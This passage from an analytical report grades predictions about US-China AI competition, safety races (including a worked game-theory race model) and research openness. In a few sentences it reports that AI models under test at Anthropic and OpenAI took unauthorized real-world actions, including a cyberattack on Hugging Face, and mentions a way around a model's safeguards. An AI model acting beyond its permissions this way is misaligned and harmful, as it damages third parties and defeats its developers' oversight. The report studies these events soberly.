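| Average | 17 | 33 |

China therefore had about half the AI capability of the United States. Its only lead was in data, which Ding measured by the number of mobile phone users because he had no better figure for both countries. Some people in China's industry argued that data mattered most, and the index allows a test of that argument. If data counts w times as much as each other driver, the two countries tie when

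48.5 + 20w = 124.6 + 5.5w

which gives a w of about 5.2. Data would have to matter about five times as much as chips, research or commercial activity. In practice user data has mattered less than people expected in 2018. Without it, China's average is 16 and the American one is 42.

Ding called the index a first attempt and thought it was too early for firm conclusions about the long run, so it is not a forecast. Of the drivers in the index, hardware had the widest gap, with an American score eight times China's, and that gap proved the hardest to close.

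Hogarth reached a similar view three months later. He called semiconductors "arguably the weakest link" in China's AI strategy, and noted that China was spending $260 billion a year on imported chips and related products, recently more than it spent on oil. He was more optimistic about China's research. North American and European researchers were still the most influential, but one American dean estimated that China's share of papers submitted to big AI conferences had risen from 5 to 50 percent in a decade. Hogarth thought it reasonable to assume the gap in influence would start to close.

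### The best models

Comparable scores for 2020 are scarce, but the largest language models give a rough idea of the gap between the two countries. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Huawei announced a Chinese model of similar size in April 2021. Size is a poor guide to quality, so the real gap may have been more than a year. China had not caught up in large language models, the kind of AI that mattered most afterwards.

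The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, is a better measure for later years. Epoch AI found that every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models reached the same level seven months later on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

American models were still ahead in late 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 in November, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, which tests models with its own index, also ranked American models first and second that month (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

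Estimates of the gap can look very different without disagreeing much. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A few percent can take months to make up. On Epoch AI's index, the best openly downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points in 2026, which was less than 5 percent of the top score but equal to four months of progress. The index also has no natural zero, so a percentage of its score means little. Months are the better unit because they show how long a Chinese customer would wait for what an American can already buy.

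### Compute

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. About 72 percent of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites shares of about 70 and 15 percent for 2025. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's supply. These figures use different definitions, so the lower share in the more recent estimate does not show that China's share has fallen. All of them give the United States roughly five to seven times as much compute as China.

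The compute gap is even wider between single data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest in China. They used satellite images of the cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Three buildings were running, with compute equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

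That figure is imprecise because the estimate for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Comparing single sites also exaggerates the national gap if China spreads its chips over more places. Still, the United States is clearly ahead and should stay ahead for a while. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

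Hogarth's remark about chips has therefore held up well. The best Chinese chips had about a tenth of the performance of the leading American ones in 2018 and now have about a third, but Epoch AI describes their software as buggy and poorly documented. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied performance by quantity and found that Huawei would produce about 25 times less compute than Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up, mainly because export controls limit how it can expand.

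### Research, factories and electricity

China has done much better in research. In 2020 it overtook the United States in its share of citations to AI journal articles, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report. The United States still led in the number of conference papers and in citations to them. In the 2025 edition, China had the largest share of all AI publications and citations, but American institutions had produced more of the 100 most cited papers than any other country's. The gap did start to close, as Hogarth assumed, and China passed the United States on volume. In April 2026 the technology news site Futurism concluded from that year's edition that China was "clearly taking the lead".

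Chinese factories are far ahead of American ones in automation. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States. China's share of the world total was 54 percent, up from 44 percent in 2020. Many of these machines repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so the figures are better evidence about manufacturing than about AI. But they show that China has many more places to install smarter machines when those arrive.

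Electricity is another Chinese advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of power generation that could help China narrow the gap. But Horinger has plenty of power, and power can't replace good chips.

### Why the answer depends on the scale

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Rhodium Group, compared China with the G7 countries and some of their partners at each layer of the competition. It found China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. The G7 side dominated semiconductors, cloud computing and digital services, and was slightly ahead in communications networks. AI models were a tie. Epoch AI's seven-month gap and Rhodium's tie may both be right, since a customer who wants a model for routine office work can ignore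 a gap that matters to someone looking for flaws in software.

A single answer depends on how much weight each layer gets. Ding gave his four drivers equal weight. Schmidt spoke of dominating "the industries of AI", which suggests counting sales, and by that measure China was far behind in 2026. Counting robots or papers instead could put China ahead.

Ding has since argued for judging China by how widely new technologies spread through its economy, rather than by its ability to invent them. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), his testimony to the Senate's intelligence committee, he said that by this measure China was "far from being a science and technology superpower". This makes China's strength in robots and devices less impressive, because a few advanced industries can coexist with many firms that have barely changed.

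The scales also affect each other. Surprisingly, a country with a fifth or less of American compute has stayed within seven months of the best American models. Following takes fewer resources than leading, because a follower can use published methods and train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese developers may fall further behind. If that happens, the model gap could start to look more like the compute gap. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported in January 2026 that Chinese technology leaders were already playing down hopes of overtaking the United States.

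### Whether the warning defeated itself

Schmidt wanted his warning to change American policy, and it may have done so. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and held that post when he spoke at Brookings' *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era* (2020). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* credits the commission's report with a lasting influence on policy and on who carried it out. It cites WIRED reporting that traced the October 2022 chip controls to a few officials with shared backgrounds. One was Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission and earlier run IARPA, the agency for which Allen and Chan wrote their 2017 report.

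This is evidence of the commission's influence, not the 2017 speech's. Officials could also have read the Chinese plan themselves. An East-West Center analysis found that America's political elites broadly agreed the plan was a serious threat. It also described restrictions that the first Trump administration had already imposed on Chinese investment and on sales to Huawei.

The export controls began in October 2022, so they could have affected the 2025 forecast but can't explain why China had not caught up in 2020. At the conference, Schmidt had wanted America to be "more like us" by paying for basic research and admitting talented foreigners; he had not asked for controls. Washington later made visas for skilled workers more expensive. Much of the American lead came from private spending, which Schmidt had mentioned as the good news.

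To show that the warning was self-defeating, a historian would need records or testimony that it changed a decision, and evidence that China would otherwise have overtaken the United States, which is harder to get. China's chips were far behind in Ding's 2018 index, four years before the controls, so the controls can't be the only cause of the weakness, though Somala and Bye think they are now the main obstacle for Huawei. Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China offers a test. If Chinese developers receive large numbers of these chips and the model gap shrinks faster than before, the controls had probably been holding them back. If the gap stays the same, the cause was probably something else. For now, the self-defeating explanation is plausible for 2025 but unproven, and it does not change the grade.

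### Claims table

Schmidt's remarks take up the first four rows because each reading has its own grade.

| Claim | Author and year | Kind of reasoning | Direction | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China will catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025 | Schmidt, 2017, as headlines reported him | Reliance on a stated plan | Failed: ahead in some areas, behind in models, compute and sales | Failed | Ungradeable: the change did not come |
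| The same, unless the United States acts | Schmidt, 2017, as two news reports understood him | Reliance on a stated plan | Failed for 2020; ungradeable for 2025, because Washington acted | Failed for 2020; ungradeable for 2025 | Ungradeable |
| The American lead will last five years, with parity "possibly" at the end | Schmidt, 2017, in his own estimate | Expert judgment | Held for the lead; ungradeable for parity | Held for the lead | Ungradeable: no single reason given |
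| China will dominate the AI industries by 2030 | Schmidt, 2017, relaying the plan | Reliance on a stated plan | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| China will be in step with advanced levels by 2020 | China's State Council, 2017 | Reliance on a stated plan | Partly held: in research volume, not in language models or chips | Partly held | Ungradeable: state support was one cause among several |
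| Some Chinese technologies will lead the world by 2025 | China's State Council, 2017 | Reliance on a stated plan | Held, but "some" is an easy test | Held | Ungradeable: several causes |
| China has about half of America's AI capability | Ding, 2018 | Expert judgment, using a weighted index | Ungradeable: describes 2018 | Ungradeable | Ungradeable |
| Semiconductors are the weakest link in China's AI strategy | Hogarth, 2018 | Expert judgment | Held | Ungradeable: no date | Partly held: Chinese chipmakers were small, and export controls then held them back |
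| The gap in research influence will start to close | Hogarth, 2018 | Extension of a measured trend | Held | Ungradeable: no date | Held: rising numbers of Chinese papers brought more citations |

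## Whether competition would become an arms race and weaken safety

Writers on AI use the word "race" in three senses. In a military arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to each other. In a race for the economic and technical lead, competitors try to have the best models, researchers or sales. In a safety race to the bottom, competitors cut safety work because each fears falling behind.

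By December 2026 companies and countries were competing for the lead in AI. Armed forces were adopting it quickly but spending only a small part of their budgets on it. The leading developers had published safety rules that did not exist in 2018, then loosened some of those rules, sometimes citing competitors. How much safety they gave up because of competition is still unknown.

### What the writers meant by a race

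Hogarth predicted "an accelerated arms race" between key countries. He explained that he meant this mainly figuratively, as competition in which whatever a country builds is worth more if it is ahead of its rivals. A smaller part was a literal arms race over autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. Governments now compete in his figurative sense, so the prediction held. But he was partly describing a race already under way, since his list of its key events began in 2014.

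In *AGI* (2019), a set of talk slides, Cambridge existential risk researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh lists separate competitions over research talent, business uses, emerging markets and military applications. He also notes that competition can drive innovation.

Scholars usually reserve the term "arms race" for rivals that build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI did not fit this definition. The Pentagon's AI budget request has since grown, from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024 according to Transformer. Even the 2026 request for AI and autonomous systems together was little more than 1 percent of a total request of about $1 trillion.

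### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The most precise account of how a race could weaken safety is a mathematical model from the Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Another version of the paper appeared in 2016, when the field of AI strategy was taking shape.

Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, because a team can gain at most one point by reducing safety.

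A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the added risk to those wins lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en).

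Armstrong and colleagues worked out the result for three states of knowledge. In the table, K is en − e + 1, x is a team's capability, and Δ is the best team's lead over the next best.

| What teams know | Safety they choose (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, small µ | Chance of disaster, large µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Only their own | x/K | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K), if µ < K | Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
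| Everyone's | Δ/e, for the best team | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Suppose two teams have µ = 2 and e = 1, and team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B 1.1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of 2/(1 × 2) = 1, which is complete safety, so there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.55, and A wins with a 25 percent chance of disaster.

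A's lead is 0.4, so if both know everything, A chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If A took more care, B could overtake it. At a safety level of 0.6, for example, A's score would be 0.9, and B could beat that by dropping its own safety just below 0.2. B would do so because it values a rival's victory at nothing and would rather have an almost 20 percent chance of success. When A chooses 0.4, B can only draw level by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster.

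Lowering the enmity to 0.5 raises A's safety to 0.8. B could still win by cutting its own safety below 0.4, but it already expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from letting A win, so it has no reason to try.

Averaging over every possible pair or trio of capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody's capability known | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
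| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 10 and e = 1, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

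In the model, races are always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which surprised the three researchers. But the last row of the table shows that knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. A later model on GovAI's website, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains when such knowledge makes races safer. Rivals relax when they learn that they are far apart but race harder when they learn that they are close. The danger from close races outweighs the benefit only in highly "decisive" races, in which a small lead makes victory much more likely. In the original model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

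### Which predictions anyone can observe

Outsiders can count the competitors and see roughly how capable each one is. Developers publish test results, and independent groups rank the AI models within days, so the industry most resembles the case in which every competitor knows the others' capabilities. The leading American AI models were nearly level in late 2026. If the race is decisive, the race model predicts that companies this close in capability will take little care.

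Outsiders can't observe a company's safety level directly and have to guess it from published policies, departures and testing schedules. Enmity is a feeling, so it can't be observed directly either. The model is about the chance of disaster, which can't be observed at all, since the absence of a catastrophe so far fits a low risk about as well as a fairly high one.

The model also depends on there being a single winner, who builds the first very powerful AI and ends the race. Real developers have repeatedly overtaken each other, and all have kept selling. The current competition is therefore less decisive than the one in the model, unless a company reaches a point after which nobody can catch up. This means the conclusions about more teams, enmity and information can't be graded. The easiest part to test is a smaller prediction, that a leader takes less care when a rival gets close.

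### Whether rivalry sped up AI

Hogarth wrote in his summary that the arms race would "potentially" speed up AI development and shorten the time to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. By the end of the essay, he had dropped the "potentially" and expected government money to cause the speed-up.

Development did speed up. In a 2026 memo quoted in the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns* that on August 28 OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at the time, which gave them a commercial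 reason to hurry.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distinguishes a race among a few companies from a race between two superpowers. Most of the money went into the race among companies. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI later raised billions from Microsoft instead of the government.

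China's government has not acted as though it were racing to build general AI. Its main AI plan, AI+, does not mention general AI and focuses on spreading AI through industry, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute.

Governments affected the pace in other ways. The White House's 2025 action plan called for fewer rules and faster approval of data centers, citing the need to win the AI race. But governments also slowed development. American chip controls slowed Chinese developers, and in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to shut down two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The newsletter issue *AI #173* reports that officials cited a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon had told them about.

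Hogarth was right that AI would speed up, and that competition would help cause it. He named the wrong competitors as the main cause.

### What race rhetoric did

In the model, enmity is how bad a team believes a rival's victory would be, so people can raise it through rhetoric. A country repeatedly told that its rival's success would be a catastrophe has more reason to take risks. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the dangers of both such rhetoric and an actual race. They highlighted the risks that competitors would cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict would become more likely.

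The evidence on governance is fairly strong. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of powerful models to test their safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Transformer, which describes the campaign, also counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission to the White House on AI policy. OpenAI used them to support requests that included looser copyright rules.

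The argument's effect on decisions is less clear. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order requiring safety reports from AI developers. His adviser David Sacks later defended this by pointing to R1, a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But DeepSeek released R1 the same day Trump revoked the order, so the release can't have been the reason.

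Transformer's article also draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so he supplied part of the evidence for his own prediction. Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) separately reached a similar conclusion in *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy*. They studied pairs among the United States, China and the European Union, and found that competing national stories about AI produced tensions that made wider cooperation harder. However, Transformer also noted press reports in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI.

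Several other 2026 publications, including Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* and a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School, argue that "race" is a poor description of the competition with China. They may be right, but the accuracy of the description doesn't determine whether using it does harm. The claim about conflict can't be graded, since nobody has traced a war or a military crisis to talk of an AI race.

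### Wars and defense programs

Horowitz argued in 2018 that if commercial companies kept leading AI, and armed forces could use much the same algorithms, military AI would spread quickly and moving first would bring less advantage.

The condition has largely been met. American agencies used Anthropic's Claude, a commercial model, until a dispute between the two sides, and OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026. Private Chinese companies were winning most of the contracts to build military tools on DeepSeek's models in 2025, according to *Opposing Data Centers*, an opinion newsletter mainly about another subject. It also describes a drone swarm, controlled from a single vehicle, that Chinese state television showed in March 2026, though a televised demonstration is weak evidence of how the swarm would perform in combat.

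The war in Ukraine provides better evidence. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers at bases as far away as Siberia. The drones ran on ArduPilot, free software that hobbyists use to fly model aircraft. Ukraine's security service said some relied on AI to finish the mission when they lost their signal. This is the kind of leveling Horowitz thought possible, since a poorer country used commercial parts against expensive aircraft it could not have matched.

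His article also described the opposite case, in which only the richest countries and companies could afford the compute, so AI would help the strong. Something like that has happened with the most capable models, which a few American companies control. Cheap drones spread while the best models stayed concentrated, so neither of his scenarios fits all of military AI. In Foreign Policy (2018) he added that the spread of AI would give more governments a stake in regulating it, but also more reason to act independently.

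In the opening of *Killer Apps*, which CNAS published in 2019, Scharre wrote that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into use, not that it would fall behind. According to the summary printed with a Taiwanese military journal's translation, *人工智慧軍備競賽危機* (2019), governments should design safety in from the start and work with other countries to reduce the risks.

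Pressure to deploy quickly is easy to find. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a three-day ultimatum over autonomous weapons, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on OpenAI's robotics, resigned "on principle" over how the company had handled the deal, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut the staff of the office that oversees the testing of new weapons by about half, citing efficiency rather than competition with China.

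There is much less evidence that armed forces are using unsafe AI. No public investigation has blamed an accident on a rushed AI system, and military secrecy would hide most near misses. Scharre was right about the rush, but his view that it is worse than falling behind remains a judgment, because nobody has measured either danger.

He was less accurate about the machines themselves. He wrote that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans. People still do most of the harm, but in 2026 AI models being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

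### Safety rules at the leading developers

Companies adopted safety rules despite competition, which would not have happened in a simple race to the bottom. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks for the most serious risks.

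Several AI companies later loosened or delayed their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any such change publicly. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished framework and published one in August.

In 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Futures Garden's *The AI Race*, a page on a personal website that criticizes race talk, quotes the company's explanation that stopping while others advance "could result in a world that is less safe." Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model reason the same way. The reasoning may be correct, since a careful developer that drops out leaves development to the others, but if every developer follows it, none of them pauses.

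OpenAI has also repeatedly reorganized its safety staff, and the technology news site TNW lists the teams that disappeared. The company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it 20 percent of OpenAI's compute. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left that summer.

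In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, but it did not dispute that senior staff in other teams had taken over the work on biological and cyber risks, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Where safety staff sit in a company is weak evidence of whether safety has weakened, because staff inside a product team may have less independence but more say over what the company releases.

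### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that neither was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". His posts had 169 million views within five days.

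Coxon is a useful witness because he worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and gave up equity to speak. He told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. His testimony is more limited than the headlines suggest. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". He also thought that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

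His former colleagues mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said developers kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals. Marks's statement is more directly relevant to a race to the bottom because he described the motive, while the danger Hubinger estimated would exist to some degree without any competition.

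Fortune (2026) reported that neither company immediately answered the press. According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too, calling the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports wrote that month that OpenAI had responded by saying it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

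Some evidence supports that answer. Nolan reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked the US government in July to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. Pachocki also said he favored binding rules to slow the whole industry. But a pause that lasts until an investigation ends is a modest step, and OpenAI started training its next, more powerful model the same summer.

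### Agreed limits on AI

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

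The racing model shows why such an agreement could appeal to rivals and why it might fail. In the earlier example of teams A and B with an enmity of 0.5, A expects a payoff of 0.8 and B expects 0.4 if they race. If both promise complete safety, both do better, with A expecting 1 and B expecting 0.5. But B could then break the promise, reduce its safety to just under 0.6, win, and expect almost 0.6. The agreement lasts only if A can detect cheating and respond. If enmity is 1, B gets nothing from A's success and has no reason to sign.

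The answer therefore depends on measurement. Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain of the next word as someone choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better.

In a December 4 post titled "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior and can add skills without making the model better at predicting text. Kaplan expected a limit on perplexity to push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

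Publishing the figures shows each company how close its rivals are. The GovAI model suggests that this helps if the gap is wide and hurts if it is narrow, at least while no agreement is in force. It is far too early to grade the proposal, but a rival responded constructively within a week, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic account of the race.

### Why a race to the bottom is hard to prove

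Showing that competition weakened safety would require knowing how careful the same companies would have been without it, and no comparison group exists because every frontier developer has rivals. Rising safety spending does not settle the question, since it can still fall behind what stronger models require. A company with no competitors might also have been careless, because its customers could not have switched to a more reliable product.

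Google's response to ChatGPT is the closest thing to a before-and-after test. Google had built a capable chatbot by 2021 but did not release it to the public. After OpenAI's ChatGPT became very popular in late 2022, the New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the amount of risk it would accept in releasing products. Google announced its own chatbot within weeks. A rival's success evidently made Google more willing to take risks. But the risks it had been avoiding included embarrassing errors and damage to its search business, so the episode shows that competition sped up a release but is much weaker evidence about catastrophic danger.

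Better evidence that competition weakened safety would be a record of a specific decision, such as a company canceling a test because a rival was about to launch. OpenAI's clause about competitors could produce such a record if the company ever used it. Anthropic's policy change comes close, because the company cited the conduct of others as its reason. Departing employees offer motives and impressions. Coxon, the best known of them, described pressure but did not identify any safety shortcut Anthropic had taken.

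This claim partly held. AI companies themselves report competitive pressure, and it has weakened some of their safety promises. But it has not eliminated safety rules, and its effect on the chance of disaster is unknown.

### Claims table

| Claim | Author and year | Kind of reasoning | Direction | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accelerated arms race will emerge between key countries | Hogarth, 2018 | Argument from incentives | Held in his figurative sense | Ungradeable: no date | Held: governments cite economic and military stakes |
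| The race will speed up AI development | Hogarth, 2018 | Argument from incentives | Held | Ungradeable: no date | Partly held: rivalry between companies did more than rivalry between states |
| Race rhetoric and racing may encourage corner-cutting on safety and governance | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018 | Argument from incentives | Partly held: opponents of safety rules used the rhetoric, and some company promises weakened | Ungradeable: no date | Partly held: companies cited rivals, but the effect of the rhetoric is unproven |
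| They may also make conflict more likely | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018 | Argument from incentives | Ungradeable: no case traced to them | Ungradeable | Ungradeable |
| The perception of a race will prompt countries to rush unsafe AI into use | Scharre, 2019 | Argument from incentives | Partly held: a visible rush, little public evidence of unsafe use | Ungradeable: no date | Partly held: the White House cited the race, Hegseth cited efficiency |
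| The threat will come from humans, not from the machines | Scharre, 2019 | Expert judgment | Partly held: models have also attacked companies unasked | Ungradeable: no date | Ungradeable: no reason given |
| If commercial AI leads and suits military uses, it will spread quickly and limit first-mover advantage | Horowitz, 2018 | Analogy with an earlier technology | Partly held: cheap tools spread, the best models did not | Not yet due: his period runs to 2038 | Held for the spread: armed forces adapted commercial products |
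| More teams usually, and more enmity always, raise the risk of disaster | Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Formal model | Ungradeable: nobody can observe the risk | Ungradeable | Ungradeable |
| The more teams know about capabilities, the greater the danger | Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Formal model | Ungradeable, and a later model limits it to highly decisive races | Ungradeable | Ungradeable |

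## Whether AI research would stay open, and what openness would cause

Bostrom argued in 2017 that sharing AI research would bring rivals closer together and make it harder for the leader to take care. OpenAI and Hogarth expected laboratories to share less, because criminals or hostile states might use what they published. By December 2026 the leading laboratories had become much more secretive, though commercial rivalry explains at least as much of the change as fear of misuse does. Models that anyone can download trailed those laboratories' models by a few months, and attackers were using both.

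### What can be open

Bostrom treated openness as several separate dimensions, each a matter of degree. He pointed out that even the most open laboratories of 2017 were far from the maximum, since a laboratory could install webcams and microphones and let outsiders listen to its research meetings. He reached different verdicts on different kinds of openness, and those kinds have since developed differently.

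| Kind of openness | Bostrom's view in 2017 | Leading American companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good for now, risky close to advanced AI | Keep the methods behind their best models secret |
| Data | No separate verdict | Keep it secret |
| Safety methods | Good, if they reveal little else | Publish a good deal |
| Capabilities | Mixed: helps society prepare, may intensify the race | Publish test results and some internal measurements |
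| Goals and governance | Generally welcome | Publish charters and safety policies, and revise them |

His list leaves out a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. The omission matters because he expected compute and data to stay unequally distributed even if everyone had the same code. Someone who downloads the weights benefits from the compute and data used in a training run that may have cost many millions of dollars.

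Open weights therefore help people who want to use AI more than Bostrom's kind of openness would have, though they help people who want to build it less. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Full openness exists further from the frontier, where a Swiss public consortium released a model's weights, data and training code.

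### What the laboratories stopped publishing

OpenAI published most of its research in 2018. In its charter that year, it wrote that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Hogarth quoted the passage two months later. He thought researchers would most likely stop sharing "certain key machine learning research" to avoid helping malicious actors.

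Publishing did shrink. In 2020 OpenAI published a detailed paper on its language model GPT-3 but did not release the weights, and instead sold access to the model. It said that the revenue would pay for research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused it. With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI also withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason for the time being, though he expected that to change.

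Google's reasons for restricting publication seem to have been mainly commercial. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back important papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position.

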